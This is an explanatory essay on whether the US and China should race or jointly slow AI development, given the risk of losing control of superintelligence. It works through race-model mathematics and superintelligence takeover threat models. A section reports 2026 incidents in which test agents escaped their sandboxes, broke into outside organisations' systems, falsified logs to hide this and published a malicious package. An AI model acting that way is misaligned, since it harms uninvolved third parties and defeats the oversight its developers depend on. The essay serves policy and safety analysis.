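# Arguments for de-escalating and halting an AI race when a rival may lose control of its systems

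## The race, the rival and loss of control

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Part of the debate over that competition concerns superintelligence, a still hypothetical AI system that would greatly exceed human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some writers on strategy expect the first state to have such a system to dominate all the others, and many AI scientists take seriously the possibility that its makers would fail to control it. If a government holds both beliefs, thinks its rival is close to superintelligence, and doubts that the rival can control it, the government faces a hard choice between speeding up to get there first and seeking a joint slowdown or even a halt.

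Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can no longer constrain or stop it. The term excludes misuse, where the system does what a malicious operator wants, and faults the developers can still correct. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible and accepting less safety work to do so. A state can therefore want to lead in AI without racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a paper on the strategy of a race to superintelligence, describes a general technological lead over China as the dominant aim in US politics at the time and treats a dedicated race as a separate, more radical policy.

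In a coordinated slowdown, two or more rivals limit their pace of development, each on condition that the others do the same. A halt, which some writers call a moratorium, is a coordinated stop to development beyond an agreed capability or training scale. Both differ from a state slowing down or stopping regardless of what its rival does. An objection to pausing alone is therefore not by itself an objection to pausing together.

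The last basic term is decisive military advantage, a lead large enough to defeat any rival, including one with nuclear weapons. This is very hard to achieve because a weaker nuclear power can deter a stronger one, since even the winner of a war between them would suffer terribly. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States might win an all-out war with China but will not risk losing a major American city. A superintelligence would have to remove that threat of retaliation. They argue that it would also have to arrive as a sudden leap, because with gradual progress the laggard (the side behind in capability) could build its own system and keep rough parity, or see defeat coming and interfere. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's older term, "decisive strategic advantage", means a still greater lead, with enough technological and other superiority for complete world domination.

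### Three outcomes under one name

People who warn of losing the race conflate three very different outcomes. The rival may build superintelligence first and keep control of it, which would give a hostile government a decisive military advantage. The rival may build it first and lose control of it, in which case no government would have that advantage and there would be no victor to bargain with. Or one's own side may lose control, quite possibly after winning the race.

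A calculation in Katzke and Futerman's paper shows how much depends on keeping these separate. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it, with a 10% chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China builds one instead. China would then either lose control or gain a decisive military advantage, and the United States, which cares above all about its own survival, rates those two results as equally bad. It therefore builds, because a 10% risk is better than a 20% risk. This is about as strong as a short case for racing gets, because it supports building even when the danger to humanity is taken into account.

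The answer can change if the two Chinese outcomes are not equally bad. Let *L* be the harm of a loss of control anywhere, *W* the harm of a Chinese win that stays under control, and *p* the chance that China loses control if it builds. The expected harm is 0.1*L* from building and 0.2 × [*pL* + (1 − *p*)*W*] from holding back. If China is as careful as the United States, *p* is 0.1 and the expected harm from holding back is 0.02*L* + 0.18*W*, so building is the better choice only if *W* is more than about 0.44 of *L*. On these numbers, even a government that thought Chinese domination dreadful should hold back if it considered domination less than four-ninths as bad as a threat to human survival.

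If *p* is raised to one half, however, the loss from holding back is 0.1*L* + 0.1*W*, which is worse than building for any positive *W*. A reckless rival is therefore a reason to race, at least when the only options are to build or to leave the rival free to build, and when building first does stop the rival. The danger of a rival's loss of control supports restraint only if there is a further option in which neither side builds, which Katzke and Futerman go on to introduce.

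### The standard argument for racing

The argument for racing usually rests on four premises: superintelligence could be built soon, the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, the rival is pursuing it, and nobody can stop the rival or trust it to keep an agreement. If all four are true, a state that declines to race is choosing to put itself at its rival's mercy.

The argument took its best-known form in 2024. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*, in which he wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman). In October, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in *Machines of Loving Grace* for a coalition of democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI. The U.S.-China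 Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gave the argument official backing on 19 November in its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of the report's 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed humans across all cognitive domains. Read literally, that is a lower bar than superintelligence, which affects the second premise. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state might gain from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, in which case developing it first need not bring a decisive advantage. The commission's definition came closer to superintelligence when it added that AGI would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

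Some of these positions have changed since the texts were published. Aschenbrenner's essay is evidence only of what he thought in June 2024. In February 2025 two of the commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, were still discussing the AGI proposal with Axios (2025). By that November the commission's first recommendation was a new agency to combine export controls, sanctions enforcement and technology monitoring, according to Lokmat Times' *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Its second, on the technology race with China, went into a classified annex, so the public cannot tell whether the commission still proposed an AGI programme there. Schriver and Kuiken now lead the commission, which published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November. The AI proposals in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a news summary of that report,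 are security reviews for Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and a requirement that chip exporters show that sales to China do not crowd out American needs. The summary does not mention a Manhattan Project, but this does not mean the commission has retracted the idea.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December 2026, places Amodei's company, Anthropic, among those who now want both speed limits on frontier development and the tightest possible controls on China's access to chips. They disagree with their opponents about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic and many advocates of tough controls think the United States has limited time to use its lead in computing power before models can build their successors without human help. They believe it can safely slow its own work only if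 China slows too. Their opponents, including Jensen Huang, who ran the chip company Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, expect self-improvement to be another step in normal development. The proposal from Anthropic's camp is not a coordinated slowdown as defined above, because export controls would impose China's half of it.

The premise that nobody can stop the rival depends partly on whether export controls can slow it. Rhodium Group estimates that robust enforcement would double the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to that available to Chinese firms, from 6 to 12 in 2027. By 2030 the ratio could be 17 if China's own chip production goes poorly, or 5 if it goes well. These figures are scenarios, and they measure an input to AI rather than capability itself. They suggest that the United States can slow China, but how much depends heavily on China's chip production.

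When the commission made its call, its weakest premise was about China's intentions. Mateusz, who analysed the racing argument for the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, found that the Chinese Communist Party had stated no clear view on whether it wanted AI of this kind and seemed mostly interested in specific applications. He also cites the journalist Garrison Lovely's complaint that the commission gave no evidence for its claims about what Beijing intended. If China was not racing, an American crash programme might start the race it was meant to win. Advocates of racing answer that China would race whatever the United States did. Mateusz's assessment is nearly two years old, and newer American accounts of Chinese policy do not settle whether China wants such AI. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist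 Party, describes a state-backed campaign to spread open-weight models abroad and accuses Chinese developers of copying capabilities from American ones. If the report is right, Beijing is determined to stay close to the United States and win markets, but it does not follow that Beijing is racing to build superintelligence.

Mateusz's main contribution is to separate claims that advocates of racing tend to assert together. An AI that gives one superpower a decisive strategic advantage may be possible in principle, but the United States may not be able to build it soon. Even if it can, racing may be a poor bet once other countries react. He cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as wars in which the United States could not impose its will despite having far greater power, and it has no such advantage over China today. The analogy is loose, as advocates have in mind a technology that would create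 a much larger gap. But he adds that an AI system might be able to overwhelm or badly destabilise civilisation without being able to deliver a reliable victory to any government. The worry about loss of control would then stand even if no government could gain the decisive military advantage that the argument for racing depends on.

### How close the two frontiers are

Most recent measurements put China between four and eight months behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. The research institute Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range from four to 14. It also calculates that the best open-weight models from any country, a category in which Chinese developers are strong, have trailed closed models by four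 months on average since January 2026. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, by contrast, described the gap as "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March, as Business Today (2026) reported. These findings are compatible, because a small difference in score may still take months to make up. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that, because new models arrive in jumps, the estimated lag depends on whether one compares the trailing model with the next American model above it, the next one below it, or a fitted trend line. CAISI's comparison also covers only publicly released models, so it misses any lead that a laboratory keeps in-house. In November the House Homeland Security Committee said that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in critical areas, above all cybersecurity.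 Its main example is a Chinese open-weight model that an American developer judged, in September, comparable at building cyber exploits to a model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That still implies a lag of about five months, but a lead of that length is no longer reassuring.

A gap of this size makes both fears reasonable. If the frontrunner stopped alone and the laggard kept its pace, the laggard would catch up in well under a year. Because the laggard is only months behind, its failures of control would matter almost as soon as the frontrunner's.

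### What the case for halting needs

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing by starting from the assumptions that motivate it. They grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and care most about survival. From these assumptions, they conclude that both sides should prefer mutual restraint. They take no position on how likely loss of control is. Getting from their conclusion to an actual slowdown or halt requires five premises, each of which could be false.

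The argument depends on a loss of control harming both countries. If a runaway system did damage only inside the country that built it, a ruthless rival government could take some satisfaction in the disaster and would have little reason to give anything up to prevent it.

The argument for de-escalation assumes that racing makes loss of control more likely. If the chance were the same at any speed, slowing down would delay the danger without reducing it, and only a permanent halt would help.

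The case for de-escalation requires that restraint can serve each state's own interest. Katzke and Futerman think it does, because a state confident that its rival would not build superintelligence would prefer not to build it either. They call this a trust dilemma. But a state that valued victory highly enough would want to build superintelligence even if it trusted its rival not to.

The case for de-escalation depends on the alternatives being worse. A government may hope to win so quickly that the rival's system never matters, or to sabotage the rival's project before it is finished. If either approach worked reliably and without unacceptable consequences, the government would not need to negotiate.

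Finally, each side must be able to detect cheating in time to respond. The two frontiers are only months apart, so a project that went undetected for half a year could put the trailing side ahead or give the leader a lead too large to close.

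## Why a rival's loss of control harms both sides

Katzke and Futerman argue that if a country lost control of a superintelligence, its rivals would be wrong to expect most of the damage to fall on that country, as it does when a rocket explodes on a test range. They start from a premise that advocates of racing already accept.

### A system strong enough to defeat any rival

Katzke and Futerman call their reply an internal critique because they accept the premise that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and they consider what would happen if nobody were directing the system. It would be just as capable without direction. If a superintelligence built in China could have defeated the United States on Beijing's orders, it could presumably do so without them, and it could defeat China too. The paper makes this point about the state that built the system and about humanity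 as a whole, but it applies equally to that state's rival. The United States would face the same superior force it had feared, and Beijing would be unable to call it off.

Nuclear weapons do not pose this problem, because people have to launch them. Much of a superintelligence's military value would come from its ability to pursue a goal on its own. Its developers would have to specify that goal well, and even if they did, training might give the system a somewhat different one. A capable enough system might also seek power whatever its goal was, because power is useful for most purposes.

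Katzke and Futerman also argue that if a superintelligence could give one state a decisive advantage, loss of control becomes more likely. Such a system would have to defeat today's armed forces, every other advanced AI system in existence by then, and any plausible coalition of armies and AI systems. This is a further reason to expect that the advantage would have to come from a sudden leap in capability, perhaps after AI systems had taken over the work of improving AI. Methods of control that worked on one generation might fail on a successor that was orders of magnitude more capable. Developers would have little time to find new methods, and competitive pressure would tempt them to spend even less. The leap would also leave the rest of the world without a system able to contain one that escaped.

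In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make this point using a concept from international relations. Scholars in that field describe the world as an anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above the states. A state with a decisive advantage could end the anarchy by placing itself above the others. But an uncontrolled superintelligence might take that position instead, leaving the country that won the race no better off than the country that lost.

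This argument is conditional and leaves much unproved. Katzke and Futerman argue only that the risk is higher if one accepts the racing argument's assumptions than if one does not, which would be true even if the risk rose only from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand. Their point about severity concerns what an uncontrolled system could do, not what it would do, and some failures might be harmless. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the paper for general readers, answers that one can see that racing is dangerous without being certain that control is difficult. That is fair, but a government weighing this danger against the danger of a Chinese victory needs at least a rough number for each.

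The premise of a decisive advantage is open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence, and the view of others that espionage would soon erase any lead. If they are right, Katzke and Futerman and the advocates of racing all lose their premise, but the case for racing is probably weakened more. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker has to find nearly all of its weapons, because a few surviving ones could destroy several cities. An uncontrolled system could do terrible harm to both countries without doing anything that difficult, which supports Mateusz's view that the danger does not depend on anyone being able to win.

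### Escaped agents in 2026

Nobody can test these claims on a superintelligence, but there is evidence about who is harmed when a less capable system escapes. In 2026 several American companies found that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had left the environments set up for them and entered other people's computers.

In the worst known case, in July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and had reduced their usual refusals for the test. According to OpenAI (2026), the models inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the test's solutions, and broke into its production systems to get them. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents were involved and that they tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*,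 they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and exposed a limited amount of private data, as well as credentials for the company's internal messaging. OpenAI said that customer data and services were unaffected.

Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion itself. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the attack to 11–13 July and OpenAI's discovery of suspicious activity on its own systems to 19 July, so OpenAI, whose agents had escaped, noticed only about six days after the attack ended. OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments, according to its own technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

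The agents also affected other outsiders, mostly in small ways. Fortune (2026) reported in September that agents had made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, leaving links there to help one another with their tasks. Business Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reported that by the start of October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and still described Hugging Face as the most severe case.

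The clearest example of an agent crossing a national border came in June, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from one Australian government agency, failed, and then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called it possibly the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website. The agent read internal program files and left a small test file on the server, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The agency that runs the portal rated the impact as "low", and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called it "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

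OpenAI's delay in reporting the break-in angered the Australian government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline drawn from documents tabled in parliament, shows that the break-in took place on 19 June and that OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August. OpenAI did not write to the Australians until 10 September, nearly 12 weeks after the break-in, and it sent the email to a public inbox for security tips, where nobody noticed it until the next day. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed with a parliamentary inquiry that Australia might never have discovered the breach without that email. By then the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites.

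OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to review its own tests. It checked more than 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* describes the incidents. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data and carried on after recognising that the system was real. Another model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded in the hour before it disappeared. An internal research model stopped after concluding that its target was real. The earliest case dated from April, and two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

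The evidence on Meta and Google is thinner. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026), an article on a small news site, lists Meta among the companies that disclosed an agent's escape from a test environment into an outside organisation's systems. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, on the Ukrainian site bzh.life, mentions reports that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May. Cross also cites a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%), which suggests that the companies' cases were not just bad luck.

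Most of those harmed had no part in the tests, and in several cases they did not know that anything had happened. The agents looked for data wherever they expected to find it, regardless of company or national boundaries. Every developer involved was American, so the cases are not evidence of how often Chinese laboratories have such failures. From Beijing's perspective, however, the United States is the rival whose systems keep escaping. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger for the incident channel the two governments have agreed on. Australia, an American ally, waited 12 weeks for an email, so there is little reason to expect that a rival government would hear sooner.

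### How far these cases are from a permanent loss

Some people already call these events losses of control. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). The same month, the computer scientist Stuart Russell spoke of "significant loss of control events" and said that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. A United Nations scientific panel on AI uses a stricter definition, which Hindustan Times reports as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. By that definition, OpenAI lost control of its agents in July for some days at most. People stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the research prototype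 involved.

Developers would lose control permanently only if a system kept running on machines they could not reach, withstood attempts to remove it, and was strong enough to hold out against governments. None of the agents described above did that, and their aims were narrow. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The companies had also weakened or removed safeguards to run the tests, and Anthropic says the protections on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. This is some reassurance about products on sale, but less about a race, in which the most dangerous systems would probably be internal prototypes much like the one OpenAI was testing.

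We have only forecasts of how quickly the gap might close. Amodei wrote in September that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He runs one of the companies in question, so he has both inside knowledge and an interest in how governments respond, and the period he named has not yet begun. Both countries could survive even the disaster he describes. Some speculation has also gone beyond the evidence. When outages hit American aviation and banking in November, the homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK reports that investigators and the companies traced the outages to ordinary faults, including a router installation and a software bug.

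The incidents therefore support the claim that harm spreads, but they provide very little evidence that it would be catastrophic. A government could accept that they all happened and still decide to harden its own networks instead of negotiating, much as Kwon advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites. That is a sensible response to agents like those of 2026, but it would not be enough against a system that, by assumption, can defeat a great power's military.

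### Why building wins in the 10% and 20% example

Shared harm does not by itself make restraint the better choice. The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that a threat to humanity is by extension a threat to every nation's survival, so states that put survival first should want to remove it. Katzke and Futerman accept his premise but reply that a state may still live with the threat to humanity, because removing it would expose that state in particular to a more likely threat. In their example, the United States accepts a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence to avoid a 20% chance that China builds one.

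Building wins in the example partly because a controlled Chinese victory is rated as badly as a catastrophe. The United States counts the whole 20% as total loss whether China would keep control of its system nine times out of ten or never, so the rival's possible loss of control, which is supposed to be the reason for restraint, does not affect the calculation. The equal rating may be accurate for the leaders of a defeated government, but it makes less sense for their citizens, who would outlive a conquest but not an extinction. Katzke and Futerman do not ask states to be as selfless as the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered the chance during the Second World War that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere, and said that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

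The example also offers only two choices, to build or to hold back alone. Suppose the two governments could agree that neither would build, and that the agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to 5%. Holding back would then carry a 5% risk, compared with 10% for building, so the United States should prefer it even under the equal rating. On these numbers, even an imperfect agreement would be enough if it cut the chance that China builds by more than half.

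### A worked comparison with an agreement

The numbers in this example are invented to show which assumptions the result depends on. A catastrophe counts as a loss of 1, a rival's controlled victory as a loss of 0.5, and one's own controlled victory as no loss. If both sides race, each wins half the time. A win by one's own side carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a win by the rival, which is more careless, carries a 30% risk.

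If both race, the expected loss is

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5) = 0.375.

Now suppose that both slow down. They still build superintelligence in the end, and each still gets there first half the time, but the extra care brings the risk down to 2% on both sides. If both keep to the deal, the expected loss is

0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5) = 0.265.

In the remaining case, the rival cheats, races in secret and wins. Its 30% risk then applies in full, so the loss is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65.

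Let *q* be the probability that the slowdown holds. Agreeing to it is better than racing if 0.265*q* + 0.65(1 − *q*) is less than 0.375, which is true when *q* is above about 0.71. A government should therefore agree if it puts *q* at three in four, but not if it puts it at two in three.

A slowdown that holds cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 2%, but it also raises the chance of a controlled victory by the rival from 35% to 49%, because a careful rival is more likely to succeed. A state that considers defeat as bad as catastrophe therefore gains little from the deal. If the state rates the loss from a rival's victory at 1, the same as catastrophe, instead of 0.5, the deal has to hold with a probability of about 0.92 to be worthwhile. If it rates that loss at 0.2, a probability of about 0.53 is enough. The case against the deal thus depends mostly on rating defeat and catastrophe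 equally, which also favoured building in Katzke and Futerman's example.

It might seem that a more reckless rival would make an agreement much easier to accept. The effect is smaller than one would expect, because a reckless rival also makes it worse to be cheated:

| Rival's risk when racing | Loss if both race | Loss if the rival cheats and wins | Probability of holding that the deal needs |
|---|---|---|---|
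| 10% | 0.325 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 30% | 0.375 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 60% | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

Katzke and Futerman say that the worse a race would be compared with mutual restraint, the less confidence in the other side an agreement requires. AI Frontiers concludes that states will therefore tolerate weaker verification. In the table, the required probability also falls as the rival's risk rises, but only from 0.71 to 0.65 when that risk doubles from 30% to 60%. Even that drop assumes that a reckless rival becomes as careful as anyone else once it has signed. If its risk fell from 60% to 20% instead of 2%, the deal would again need a probability of about 0.71.

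The calculation also favours the slowdown by assuming that slower development makes control much more reliable and that the two sides are evenly matched. Without that improvement in control, the deal would bring no benefit. A frontrunner that expected to win 80% of the time would have an expected loss of only 0.21 if it raced. Under a slowdown that reduced its chances to 50%, its expected loss would be 0.265 even if the rival never cheated, so it would refuse. A state might accept a halt more easily. If neither side builds superintelligence, and the state counts a world without it as no loss, the halt needs only about a 0.42 probability of holding. This figure leaves out any benefits superintelligence might have brought.

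Early detection changes the result far more than the rival's recklessness. If a state always caught cheating soon enough to resume the race on equal terms, its expected loss if cheated would be 0.375, the same as if it had never signed, and the deal would be worth trying at any probability above zero that it would hold. If the state caught cheating in time in half of all cases, the deal would need a probability of holding of about 0.56. If it did so in 80% of cases, the required probability would be about 0.33. A government that thought its rival would probably cheat could therefore still gain by signing, if it was likely enough to detect the cheating before the rival's lead was too large to close.

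## How racing makes loss of control more likely

The comparison between racing and a slowdown assumed that slower development would make catastrophe much less likely. The usual reason for expecting this is that competition discourages precautions. Testing a system, confining it and monitoring it take time, staff and computing power that its developers could use to make it more capable. A developer that fears coming second is tempted to do less of this work. Cutting back lets it move faster, which tempts its rival to cut back too. If races work this way, a government that speeds up because its rival is careless will make the rival even more careless.

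### A race between teams that can skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this idea, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster.

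The winner of a safe race gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If a rival builds a safe AI, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, measures how bad the rival's safe win is for that team. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. The number μ determines how much ability matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops every precaution gains one point, which will seldom change the result if μ is 10 but is enough to beat any fully safe team if μ is 0.5.

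Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, compared with seeing a rival win, is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But its AI is now more likely to fail in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, and therefore

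*s* = μ/(*ne*), or 1 if that is larger than 1.

In the paper's results, when μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which gives an 80% chance. If *e* falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, but five choose a level of 0.4.

Higher enmity (*e*) can give a team a reason to cut safety. Suppose μ = 1 and two teams are both fully safe. At *e* = 1, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to about 0.54. At *e* = 0.5, the same cut lowers its expected payoff from 0.75 to about 0.74.

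In the model, each team's cuts to safety lead the other to cut further. At *e* = 1, a team facing a fully safe rival does best with a safety level of about 0.82. The rival's best reply to 0.82 is about 0.70, the best reply to that is 0.62, then 0.57, continuing down towards 0.5. At 0.5, each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would have been if both had stayed fully safe.

At *e* = 0.5, a state's best reply to a rival with safety level *r* is (1 + 2*r*)/3. A state that would be perfectly careful against a careful rival will therefore drop to 0.6 against a rival at 0.4, and to one third against a rival that takes no precautions. This supports the claim that carelessness spreads, but the same formula also allows safety to recover. The reckless rival's best reply to one third is about 0.56, the first state's best reply to that is about 0.70, and the two climb back towards complete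 safety. When enmity is moderate, then, a reckless rival lowers a careful state's safety only while the rival misjudges its own interest, perhaps because it does not believe in the danger. When enmity is high, both sides can fully understand the danger and still end up at 0.5.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues expected more teams and more enmity to raise the danger, but were surprised that more information does too. If each of *n* teams with enmity *e* knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the largest risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses Δ/*e*, up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's, and Δ/*e* is the highest safety level the leader can choose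 without making that worthwhile.

For μ = 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. When enmity (*e*) is 0.5, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than each team knowing only its own. But when enmity is 1 and capability matters more (μ = 2), two teams face a 42% risk if all capabilities are public and a 33% risk if each team knows only its own.

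Published tests show China four to eight months behind the United States, and the two countries cannot unlearn this. Their position is therefore closest to the model's public case, in which each side knows the other's capabilities, with a small lead (Δ), although each can still hide unreleased models. In this case, a leader with a lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of only 0.1 at full enmity and 0.2 at half enmity. Nobody knows how to convert months into the model's units, so these figures show the direction of the effect but not its size.

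At *e* = 1, where Armstrong's model gives its grimmest results, a team gets 0 whether its rival builds a safe AI or causes a disaster, so it has no reason to care whether the rival stays in control. Katzke and Futerman's example of a 10% and a 20% risk has the same limitation. The problem disappears when *e* is below 1, and some newer models, such as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), allow catastrophe to be worse than losing. Somebody also always builds the AI in Armstrong's model, so it can explain why racing states would be careless, but it can't be used to determine whether they would prefer to stop.

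### Luck and desperate laggards

In Armstrong's model the highest score wins for certain, and real research is less predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their version of the race, which has two states, the chance that state *i* beats state *j* is

exp(*mk*ᵢ) / [exp(*mk*ᵢ) + exp(*mk*ⱼ)],

where *k* is capability minus safety and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If two equal states start level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 52% when *m* is 1, and to about 73% when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into Armstrong's.

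In a later model, decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly improves a state's odds of winning. Public knowledge of each side's capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness (*m*) is high, above 6 in the main numerical example. Below that, openness reduces risk, since a state that can see it is far behind has little to gain from gambling, and a leader with a close rival gains less from skimping on safety. Armstrong's warning about too much information therefore applies mostly to the last stretch of a race, when both sides know what they have to build.

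Emery-Xu and colleagues then drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are also dangerous, both sides take fewer precautions, because neither gets the full benefit of its own care. This is closer to what happened in 2026, when prototypes from more than one company escaped before anyone had won the race. They also consider states that differ in how much they mind a disaster and, by analogy with research on military casualties, suggest that democracies mind more than autocracies. Even if that analogy is wrong, a state that minds more still lowers its safety when it races one that minds less.

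The historical cases are less persuasive than the mathematics. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built long-range missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The United States had hurried to close a gap that did not exist, which is a useful warning about estimates of a rival's progress. But the episode is evidence about how many weapons a state builds, not about whether a hurried state skimps on precautions, which is the claim about AI.

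*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, adds the option of waiting. In its model, two states learn more about a technology as time passes. In each round, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker and safer one, or wait. Winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and a disaster −1, with *e* always below 1, so a disaster is worse than defeat. States still cut corners on safety, and more enmity either raises the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged.

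Stafford and colleagues differ from Armstrong on close races. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or too far behind to have a real chance of winning, prefers to wait, which makes the race safer than one in which the two are level. A very hostile laggard whose cruder technology might still win will gamble on it. The risk then falls if the laggard catches up, because it can reach the same performance more safely. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep China a few months behind, since a narrow lead over a bitter and capable rival may be worse than a wide lead or none. Stafford and colleagues warn against turning the result into a general rule about widening or closing gaps.

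A leader in this model may also deploy early so that a reckless laggard cannot cause a disaster. That is the best argument for racing an unsafe rival, and deploying early can be the right choice for the leader. But the leader then takes a risk it would have avoided against a careful rival.

Better safety technology can make an eventual disaster more likely. In one example, with *e* = 0.3, both sides always deploy their most powerful version if the chance of a disaster each time is below about 17%, and both hold back if it is above about 20%. A modest improvement that lowers the chance from just above 20% to just below 17% therefore leads both sides to deploy when they would otherwise have held back, which raises the overall risk.

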